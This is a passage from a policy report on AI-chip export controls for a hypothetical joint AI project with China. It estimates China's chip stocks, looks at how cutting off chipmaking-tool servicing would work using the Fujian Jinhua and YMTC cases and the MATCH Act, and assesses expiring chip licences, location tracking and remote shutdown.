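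The newest chips have a smaller advantage in inference (running a trained model) than in training, because inference usually depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. IFP estimated that H200s were nearly as cost-effective as Blackwells for many inference tasks, though Blackwells were up to five times better at the tasks that suited them best. For training, a Chinese company could match an American Blackwell cluster with H200s at about 50% higher cost. A Chinese official expects inference to take up 85% of the country's AI computing by 2030, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). If he is right, most of China's AI computing would be work that older chips do well.

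China may have spare capacity too. ChinaTalk tried to estimate China's stock of chips from the work they do, and assumed that only about 20% are busy at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet installed. Raising that share to 40% would double the fleet's output without new chips, enough to offset about seven years of failures at 9% a year. But the 20% is a guess based largely on conversations, and Chinese companies complain of a shortage. An analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* says buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips. Some of the idle chips may be in the wrong place or too poorly connected to be useful.

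Growth in world capacity could also slow. The capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If world capacity only doubled each year, China's imported chips would take about three years, instead of two, to fall to a tenth of their initial share.

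### How many chips could China have?

Recent licences give some idea of what relief might deliver. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). By May 2026 BIS had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia H200 and comparable AMD MI325X chips, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

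Deliveries were far smaller. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) pointed out that the committee's records listed the approved orders as "not shipped". Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026), and in July the head of BIS told Congress that there had been very few deliveries, according to HeadTopics. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. That is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, and nobody has publicly explained the difference.

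Estimates of China's total AI computing capacity vary widely. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated 2.8 million, about 14% of the world's capacity, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Its median estimates by source were about 1 million rented abroad, 900,000 made by Chinese companies, 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies and 450,000 smuggled.

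Later estimates are higher. In October, IFP put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post. The German article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* gave IFP's figure for the end of 2026 as 1.7 million, but that does not fit IFP's other numbers. According to Mint, IFP counts about 1 million rented H100-equivalents and says they make up 24% of the total, which implies a total of a little over 4 million. If the total is 4.6 million, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would equal about 13% of China's capacity, not a third. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that China rented about 1.2 million H100-equivalents suitable for frontier work and that rented computing was about a fifth of its total, which suggests a total of around 6 million.

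Chinese statistics provide a rough check on IFP's total. The official quoted by 24 Chasa said that China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of September, up 146% in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If he was counting 16-bit operations, that is the capacity of about 2.6 million H100s. IFP's total, excluding rented and smuggled chips, is about 2.5 million, though the close match may be a coincidence.

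If China started with computing capacity equal to 4.6 million H100s, and each licensed chip counts as one H100, delivering every approved chip would have raised that capacity by 19%. The licensed chips would have made up 16% of the new total. The roughly 80,000 chips that Nvidia may have sold would add less than 2%, but the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell would have added about three-quarters. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned those applications without approving them. If relief from export controls let companies fill orders on this scale, American chips delivered during the joint project could soon outnumber all the chips China had before it joined.

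Many of the chips would also still be fairly new after several years of relief. If deliveries doubled each year for four years, more than half of the chips would be less than a year old when China left.

### When would a cutoff bite?

Investment plans would suffer first, within days or weeks. Two days after BIS announced its rule on rented computing in November 2026, Tencent's president said that reduced access to advanced chips could make a future AI model take longer to develop. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre expansion. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance. The paused loan is stronger evidence than the executives' statements, because companies have an interest in exaggerating or playing down the damage.

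China's total computing capacity would fall noticeably short of its plans within about a year. Before the November rule, IFP expected China to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about 65% of them on American-designed chips. If all deliveries of foreign chips stopped at the start of that year, China would end 2027 with about 6 million H100-equivalents, which is 30% less than forecast and puts it six or seven months behind the forecast path. If it also lost its rented computing, it would have about 5 million and be some ten months behind. These estimates ignore chip failures and assume that Chinese chips supply a third of capacity now, as in ChinaTalk's April count, and that Chinese factories produce as much as IFP's forecast implies. The losses would be larger if the factories produced less.

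ChinaTalk's model of the November rule gives delays of a similar size. In the model, each additional tenth of China's rented computing that the rule stops sets China's frontier computing back a little more than a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk warns that this measures computing, not capability, and that the gap between American and Chinese models is probably narrower.

Training frontier models on the delivered chips would become difficult after one to two years. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if China's stock at the cutoff could match the other members' largest run in two months, it would need ten months to match their largest run a year later and more than four years to match their largest run a year after that. Having five times as many chips would gain China only one more year.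 China could still train smaller models, and efficient algorithms might make some of them very capable.

As the chips aged, running existing models would be the last use to suffer. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls are less able to stop an individual training run than to hold back a whole AI ecosystem, which also needs computing power to serve its users. A defector that had already trained the model it wanted could keep using it for years, though it would struggle to serve many more customers. At a failure rate of 9% a year, about half the chips would still work after seven years.

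The other members could therefore expect a cutoff of new chips to weaken China's position in frontier AI after a year or two, if the world's AI computing capacity kept growing at about its recent rate and China could not replace most of the imports. The threat of a cutoff would deter a government planning to compete for a decade far more than one that wanted a single result in six months.

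## Can chipmaking tools and know-how already in China be cut off?

China's own factories would keep making AI chips after a ban on chip imports. Their lithography and etching tools can last for decades, and China would keep the ones it had bought. But these tools need parts, software updates and visits from engineers, which the other members of a joint project could cut off at the same time as chip sales. How much this hurt China would depend on how long its factories could keep the tools running without that support.

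### What a machine needs after delivery

Chip factories, or fabs, make chips on silicon discs called wafers, which pass through many different tools. ASML makes most of the lithography tools. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, makes tools that etch the wafers and deposit layers on them. Both companies keep full-time staff in their customers' fabs. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, these staff constantly maintain and calibrate the tools and swap parts, because a fab loses money whenever a tool is idle.

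Several companies supply the parts for lithography machines. Many of the machines get their light from a laser that wears out. An ASML engineer replaces it, usually with one from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. ASML's lenses and mirrors come only from Carl Zeiss in Germany. ASML wrote in its 2024 annual report that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not supply it for a prolonged period, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on the five largest toolmakers. If ASML cannot replace Zeiss, a Chinese repair firm is unlikely to do so soon.

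The five toolmakers are ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Together they have 80–85% of the world market. China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, which was 39% of their revenue and 66% more than it spent in 2022.

Counts of chipmaking machines in China vary with what they include. ASML's China manager said in 2023 that the country had about 1,400 of the company's measuring and deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*. An estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives at least 340 DUV machines in late 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The smaller figure probably covers only immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, which print finer patterns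 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. China has no commercial extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, because the Dutch government has barred ASML from selling them there since 2019.

China provided 19% of ASML's revenue, from machines and services combined, in the first nine months of 2026. Servicing tools in China therefore cannot bring in "as much as 25%" of ASML's income, the figure ChinaTalk gives for allied companies. That figure may instead be the share of a company's worldwide income that comes from service. If service also made up a quarter of ASML's revenue from China, a ban on service alone would cost the company about 5% of its total revenue.

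### Fujian Jinhua loses its suppliers

Two Chinese memory-chip makers have already lost foreign support. State-backed Fujian Jinhua had built a $6 billion plant in south-eastern China when the US Justice Department accused it of stealing American technology. BIS added the company to its Entity List on 30 October 2018. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) warned that the plant would soon have substantial production capacity.

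Applied Materials' staff left the day Washington announced the ban, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). Lam and KLA recalled their engineers. ASML pulled out within days, abandoning work on a second production line. Jinhua had been making 5,000 usable wafers a month on a pilot line, and its deadline for starting full-scale production of about 60,000 a month was only months away.

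Jinhua also depended on another company for its manufacturing process. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, was developing the memory technology under a licensing agreement but suspended the work on 31 October. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reports that by early 2019 more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua had gone home. The plant was due to stop production by March, about five months after the ban, when its imported materials would run out. Until then it could run only at pilot scale.

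Jinhua survived, but the cutoff set it back several years in a fast-moving industry. In *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market*, from November 2024, Han named it among the Chinese companies competing in an older type of memory chip. Han also wrote that Jinhua had recently emerged from US sanctions, so a change in its legal position may have helped it return.

### Yangtze Memory keeps going

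Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes NAND flash, the memory that phones and data centres use for storage. In October 2022 BIS restricted American tools and workers at advanced Chinese fabs, and in December it put YMTC on the Entity List. A UBS analyst expected the Chinese memory industry to find it very hard to keep functioning, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war China's top memory chip maker YMTC test limits innovation*.

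YMTC did struggle at first. It lost 19.2 billion yuan in 2023 on revenue of 18.7 billion, though the memory market slumped worldwide that year, according to *Chinese chipmaker YMTC files for $4.6 billion STAR market IPO* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *China's premier memory maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions* in Tom's Hardware quoted an assessment that YMTC could no longer expand its fabs.

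YMTC expanded anyway. By the end of 2024 its two fabs in Wuhan could process 160,000 wafers a month, and analysts expected it to add 65,000 more in 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Its share of the world NAND market grew from under 1% in 2020 to just over 5% in 2023. It reached about 14% of shipments in the second quarter of 2026, according to *China's YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND maker* (Tom's Hardware). A third fab is due to start production by the end of 2026.

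YMTC's technology also advanced. Memory makers store more data on a NAND chip by stacking more layers of cells. YMTC's best product in 2022 had about 232 layers, and the research firm TechInsights later took apart a YMTC chip with 294, as Silicon UK's *YMTC Achieves Memory Breakthrough In Spite Of US Sanctions* reported. According to YMTC's prospectus, its fabs ran at 98% of capacity. That is better evidence than its record profits, because much of those came from high memory prices.

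### Why did one stall and the other grow?

Jinhua lost nearly all its suppliers at once, whereas YMTC lost mainly its American ones. ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service advanced tools in Chinese fabs. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) reports that YMTC was using tools from the Chinese companies AMEC, Naura and Piotech for more of its production steps in 2024, but still relied on ASML and Lam for key tools. YMTC's growth is therefore weak evidence of how a Chinese fab would do if Dutch and Japanese suppliers left too.

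The two companies were also at different stages. YMTC had been mass-producing chips of its own design since 2019, and its staff knew how to run the process. Jinhua had not finished installing its equipment, and much of its process knowledge belonged to UMC. If the other members cut off China after several years of relief, most of the fabs they had helped equip would be running at full scale, as YMTC's were, and the members would have less leverage over them than over fabs still under construction.

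NAND is also unusually easy to make without the best lithography. YMTC competes by stacking layers and bonding wafers together, which doesn't require EUV machines, and Chinese companies are already at or near the frontier in etching and deposition tools. AI processors need much finer patterns. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes them for Huawei by pushing DUV machines to their limits, so it would probably suffer more than YMTC if ASML left China.

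Two cases are too few to tell how much each of these differences mattered. But YMTC shows that a large fab can keep running for at least three and a half years after losing American service if other suppliers stay.

### Who may service the machines now?

The American rule of October 2022 covers people as well as goods. US citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to help Chinese fabs make advanced chips from anywhere in the world, so Applied Materials, Lam and KLA cannot service tools in those fabs without one. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* described a way around the rule. Lam could not ship a certain etching chamber to China from its American factories, but it could legally sell an advanced fab the same chamber from its Malaysian factory if no Americans helped make, sell, install or service it. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to advanced chipmaking equipment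 made outside the US, which should have narrowed such gaps, but it exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

The Dutch government controls the sale of many of ASML's machines. It restricted the best DUV machines in 2023, and since 7 September 2024 ASML has also needed a Dutch licence to export two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. But ASML is still allowed to service machines in China that it could no longer sell there, and Japan allows Tokyo Electron to do the same.

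The three governments have argued since the American rules began over whether to let their nationals service machines in China. According to The Wire China, the American position was the strictest. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told the magazine that Japan could accept losing Chinese profits but not a conflict with the United States. Japan might therefore follow an American decision to end service after a Chinese breach, even if reluctantly.

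Congress may soon pass a law pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking tools and servicing. Members of both parties introduced the bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, in April 2026. The Senate version would give the two countries 150 days to match the controls, with a possible extension of up to 90, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign companies itself, using the foreign direct product rule.

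The drafts differ on how strictly they would limit servicing. The March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) called for allies to deny all licences for servicing at the Chinese facilities it covered. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported a softer version that still required the licences but dropped the policy of denying them. Zhang says the Senate text keeps that policy and applies it to repairs and software updates.

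Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to put the act in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Congress has not yet released the final text, so it is unclear which version of the servicing rule survived. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in late November that his government was working to stop the act from passing.

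ChinaTalk argues that under the act, no later administration could relax the controls on its own, so Congress would probably have to approve any relief on chipmaking tools offered as part of a joint project. The act's timetable also suggests how long allied governments could delay after a defection. If they took the full 240 days, Chinese fabs would have eight months to buy parts and have their machines serviced, much as the Soviet Union could keep buying from Europe after the American embargo of 1980.

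### Replacing the engineers, parts and machines

Engineers may be the easiest part of the service to replace. Most of the people who service ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are Chinese, because both companies hire locally. Some work for Chinese subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, ChinaTalk expects many of these engineers to stay and do the same work for higher pay. A lithography specialist cited in the Hindustan Times article, who writes under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein, thinks a service ban would probably pass ASML's machines to Shanghai Aishengna. This Chinese company, which hopes to make lithography tools, could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them.

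Parts would be harder to replace. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply lasers, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many other parts. According to ChinaTalk, nobody knows how well these substitutes would work. It is also unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers if only ASML were barred from working on the machine. A service ban that did not name the parts suppliers could therefore let fabs keep buying foreign lasers and have Chinese engineers install them.

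Stockpiled parts could cover the gap until they ran out. In 2025 TrendForce relayed a report that China had nearly used up its stock of high-bandwidth memory and that YMTC was considering using part of its next fab for DRAM, the type of chip used to make that memory.

The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers won more than 25% of the Chinese market in 2026, up from less than 10% five years earlier. Lithography is the main exception. The House Select Committee found that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine, despite a government target of making immersion machines by 2025. UBS expects China to make immersion machines in volume within two to five years but not to match ASML's best EUV machine this decade. If UBS is right, a four-year joint project could end just as China became able to replace its imported DUV machines.

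In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) noted reports that China had built a prototype EUV machine by reverse-engineering older ASML tools, but a prototype is a long way from a machine that can run around the clock in a fab. No primary source confirmed claims from early 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, though he had an interest in playing down a future competitor.

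These estimates matter for deciding whether relief should include EUV machines. China would depend on ASML to service them for years, because no Chinese company makes anything comparable. But it would have working examples to study, and if the reports about the prototype are true, its engineers have already learned a lot from older tools.

### How quickly would chip production fall?

Experts disagree widely about what would happen without foreign service. ChinaTalk reports that some expect all the affected tools to be inoperable within a year, but itself expects that the fabs would not "screech to a halt". Bernstein's analysts thought the original MATCH Act could freeze China's advanced chipmaking capacity at its current level and make existing equipment almost impossible to maintain, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. In *New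 Momentum, Old Problems*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects output at YMTC and China's other large memory maker, CXMT, to fall if ASML abruptly stopped deliveries or service, but gives no rate.

Analysts made similar predictions about YMTC and were wrong, which is some reason to doubt the forecasts of the fastest collapse. But YMTC kept its Dutch and Japanese suppliers, so its survival does not refute those forecasts.

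The other members care less about China's total chip output than about its AI chip output, which China could protect by taking parts and engineers from other fabs. Suppose a quarter of China's immersion machines would be enough to make its AI chips. The table shows how long the fleet would take to shrink to a quarter if it lost a fixed share of its remaining machines each year. The rates are illustrative because no public figures exist for machines that have lost all foreign service.

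| Machines lost each year | Left after one year | Left after three years | Time until a quarter are left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | About 13 years |
| 25% | 75% | 42% | About 5 years |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 2 years |

Even if half the machines failed each year, China could in principle keep its AI-chip lines running for about two years by taking parts from other machines. In practice it would have less time, because parts from an older model may not fit a newer one, and a shortage of a single part could stop every machine of the same type. Diverting parts to the AI-chip lines would also hurt the rest of China's economy. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics.

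Output could also fall even if every machine kept running. Only about 40% of the chips on SMIC's advanced wafers are usable, compared with the industry's usual 80%. If its machines drifted slightly out of calibration and the usable share fell to 30%, SMIC would lose a quarter of its output. Chinese engineers might recover some of that loss with practice.

After a cutoff, China's advanced fabs would most likely stop growing within months and then decline over several years, with lithography failing first. They could collapse within a year if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States all cut off parts at once, before China had built up a stockpile. Each year of relief from export controls would make a collapse less likely, because Chinese fabs would have more time to collect spare parts and Chinese suppliers would have more time to learn to make them.

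That decline would add to the effect of a ban on chip imports. In ChinaTalk's April count, Chinese-made chips already supplied about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. If the other members stopped selling chips but kept servicing the fabs, Chinese production would gradually make up for the lost imports.

### What engineers have already learned

Much of the skill of running a fab is tacit: people learn it on the job and cannot fully write it down. An engineer learns which small change in a reading means that a tool is about to spoil a batch, or which of several adjustments will fix a fault. Micron alleged that engineers who left its Taiwanese operations took some 900 files with them, according to Lawfare, a legal website. Jinhua's partner UMC allegedly recruited the engineers as well as obtaining the files, which suggests that it thought it needed both.

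Much of the skill at Jinhua still belonged to visiting Taiwanese workers. The company at one point planned to draw a third of its staff from Taiwan, and Bloomberg's sources described the Taiwanese veterans as pivotal to setting good working practices and training younger mainland workers. That training stopped when most of UMC's engineers went home. Know-how can therefore be partly cut off as long as the people who have it are foreign and can leave.

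YMTC had got further. Americans played a key part in its rise from 32-layer chips in 2018 to about 232 layers in 2022, according to TrendForce. Simon Yang, its American chief executive since 2016, stepped down just before the October 2022 rule, and a number of other American core staff left after it took effect. The company still later made a 294-layer chip. It had added about 200 layers in the four years before the Americans left and only about 60 in the years since, but the loss of American tools may explain much of the slowdown.

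BIS could again order Americans to leave Chinese fabs, and the allies could recall their own citizens. Governments that require a licence for training could also refuse to license more courses. But none of these measures could stop Chinese engineers from using what they had already learned from foreign colleagues and courses, or from teaching it to others.

Engineers' knowledge does go out of date as tools change. Someone who has spent five years maintaining today's immersion machines would still have to learn to maintain the next model, and would find that much harder without the maker's help. This would slow China's progress after a cutoff, but it would not help the other members shut down the machines China already had.

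Training also weakens the threat to withdraw service. ASML still sends some engineers to China from the Netherlands and elsewhere for specialised maintenance, and the other members could stop those visits at once. If the joint project trained Chinese engineers to do that work too, stopping the visits would put little pressure on China.

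## Could chips be built so that permission to use them expires?

AI chips already delivered to China would keep running after a cutoff, unless they were built to need regular permission. An expiring chip licence is a cryptographic permission that someone must keep renewing. If it lapses, the chip slows down or stops. This licence is separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller. If the other members of a joint project issued the chip licences, they could let them lapse to end China's use of chips it already owned. Researchers have published detailed designs, but no company is known to sell an AI chip that works this way.

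### How the licence would work

Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a simple expiring licence that a chipmaker could add by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. Each chip has an identity number that its owner cannot easily change. The licence is a small file containing that number, a serial number of its own and a permitted amount of use. A regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the regulator holds. The firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If the owner alters the file, the signature no longer matches.

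When the chip starts up, it goes through four steps:

1. It searches its memory for a licence with a valid signature, the right identity number and a higher serial number than any it has used before.
2. It records the serial number in secure memory, so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice.
3. It adds the permitted amount of use to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs.
4. When the meter reaches zero, it stops computing until the owner supplies another licence.

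Petrie measures use in clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a chip works. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which an H100 running at about 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. The chip doesn't have to be online, because the owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip could keep running at reduced capacity after its licence runs out.

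### What China could still do after renewals stopped

Suppose the other members deliver 100,000 chips to China with 30-day licences, and stop issuing licences just after every chip has received a new one. Each chip can run for at most 720 more hours, so China has at most 72 million chip-hours left. The same chips could supply about 3.5 billion chip-hours over a four-year life, so China keeps about 2% of that. If the renewal dates were spread evenly over the month, it would keep about half as much.

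China would keep more if it could save up licences. If regulators had issued six months' worth in advance, China would have up to 432 million chip-hours, or about 12% of the four-year total. To prevent this, Petrie suggests regulators issue new licences only after the chip has sent signed evidence that it has used the old ones. China would also keep about 12% if its chips ran at a tenth of their normal speed after the licences lapsed. But in Petrie's design, a chip that loses power loses the unused part of its current licence, so power cuts and restarts would reduce what China had left.

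Even a small share of a large fleet's computing could be enough to train one dangerous model. With 500,000 H200s, China could match Grok 4's training run in about 29 days. A 30-day licence would leave it just enough time if it had prepared the run in advance and withdrew right after a renewal. A seven-day licence would leave time for only about a quarter of the run.

Frequent renewal may be difficult on existing chips. Petrie thinks these chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of secure memory, and recording a licence would use up at least one. A chip with 48 spare bits could take a new licence every month for four years, but weekly licences would use up the bits in under a year. The chip could instead generate a random number for each request and accept only a licence signed for that number. It would then need no permanent record of old licences, but the owner would have to contact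 the regulator each time the chip started up.

### Tracking and remote shutdown

Politicians and companies have mostly argued about tracking chips or shutting them down remotely. The main difference with an expiring licence is that the chip would eventually stop working even if its owner disconnected it, as China could after leaving the project.

| Mechanism | What it does | If the owner disconnects the chip | Public status in December 2026 |
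| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location check | Estimates where the chip is | The supplier loses track of it, but it keeps working | Nvidia offers it as software |
| Remote shutdown | Sends the chip a command to stop | The command never arrives, so it keeps working | Nvidia says its chips have no such feature |
| Expiring licence | Lets the chip run only while its permission lasts | It stops or slows down when the permission runs out | Published designs |

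Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common way of checking location, in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Checks from several servers can narrow down the location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

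The method also depends on a secret key inside each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that an owner who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

Location checks are useful against smuggling, but under a joint project many of the chips would be in China with the other members' permission. A check might show that a chip had moved from Shanghai to Beijing, but probably not that it had moved to an undeclared data centre across town. The check would not stop the chip from working in either case.

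On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that customers can use it to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties.

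Fleet Intelligence can report on a chip but cannot control it. Customers install the software themselves, and Nvidia describes it as read-only. It can check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but only for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not the H200s that BIS has licensed for China. If Nvidia saw one of its chips in a forbidden country, it could tell BIS or stop supplying the customer, but it could not disable the chip, as TechSpot points out.

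Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. According to Eastland, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

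The act's sponsors present it as a law against smuggling. John Moolenaar, a sponsor who chairs the House committee on China, said that China was trying to get around export controls and acquire American chips illegally, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Foster wrote in November that it was time to pass the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Like the MATCH Act, the act is due to go into the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed by 4 December.

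None of the requirements reported so far would make a chip stop working. The version the House committee approved would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfers, and that study could consider expiring licences.

### How close is a working design?

Petrie credits the idea of expiring licences to two reports from 2024. Onni Aarne and colleagues wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote a study of hardware-enabled governance for RAND. Both groups called it "offline licensing". Petrie worked out the firmware version in more detail and estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in about three months and a more robust version in six. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features,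 though Petrie could not tell how much secure memory it has to spare.

No chipmaker is known to have tried this, so his estimates remain untested. But Nvidia has built a more complicated restriction into its products. In 2021 it limited how well some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, which required the cards to distinguish mining from other work, whereas a chip licence would only have to stop all work.

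*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a more secure design that would require new chips. Chip designers would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" among the circuits that do the computing. Each block would control a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would require its own licence. A block's allowance would start at zero when the chip powered on, rise when the block received a valid licence and fall by one with each operation. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

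The blocks would take up little space. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The main drawback is the delay, since a chipmaker would have to design the blocks into a new generation of chips. Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a hardware version would take two to four years.

Petrie and others have also proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, in which a secure processor sits beside the AI chip and checks or restricts what it does. The processor could, for example, save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. An enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

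In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged that enforcement built into chips "remains largely theoretical". The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would depend heavily on monitoring chips, but it does not assume that the technology is ready. The United States and China would rely at first on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms.

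### Could China break the lock?

Most proposals for chip licences are meant to stop smugglers and thieves, but in a joint project the likely attacker would be a government that had lawfully owned the chips for years. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to resist a secret non-state project with about $1 billion to spend. He considers an attack by a state that physically possesses the chips harder to resist. If AI chips cost about $30,000 each, 100,000 of them are worth $3 billion, so China could reasonably spend more than $1 billion on unlocking them.

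The cheapest attack for China would be one that it could copy from chip to chip. For example, a flaw in the firmware might let it unlock every chip that used the same version. A later update could fix the flaw, but China would not install it after leaving the project. Nvidia's restriction on cryptocurrency mining failed on one model of graphics card in March 2021, when the company accidentally released a driver that removed it.

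Physical attacks are slower because someone has to repeat them on each chip. If unlocking one chip took ten hours and China had 100 workstations running day and night, unlocking 100,000 chips would take about 14 months. If the world's AI computing capacity kept tripling each year, the share held in China's chips would by then have fallen to about a quarter of what it was when China left. These numbers are invented, but they show that an imperfect lock could still be useful if breaking it took long enough.

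While China was still a member, inspectors and cameras could help detect tampering, but Chinese engineers could practise on a few chips in secret. Once China left, they could work on all of them openly, and the lock would have to hold without help from inspectors.

If China stole the regulator's private key, it could sign its own licences and would not need to attack the chips. Petrie suggests keeping the key in specialised secure hardware, requiring several parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. A thief would then have to steal several keys to unlock even one batch. The chipmaker's signing key needs similar protection, because someone who had it could install firmware that did not check for a licence.

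Supporters of these mechanisms generally accept that they will be imperfect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes requiring periodic authorisation for AI chips, says that such features would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work but could not replace export controls. The other members of a joint project should therefore approve only shipments they could tolerate if the lock failed.

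### The dispute over back doors

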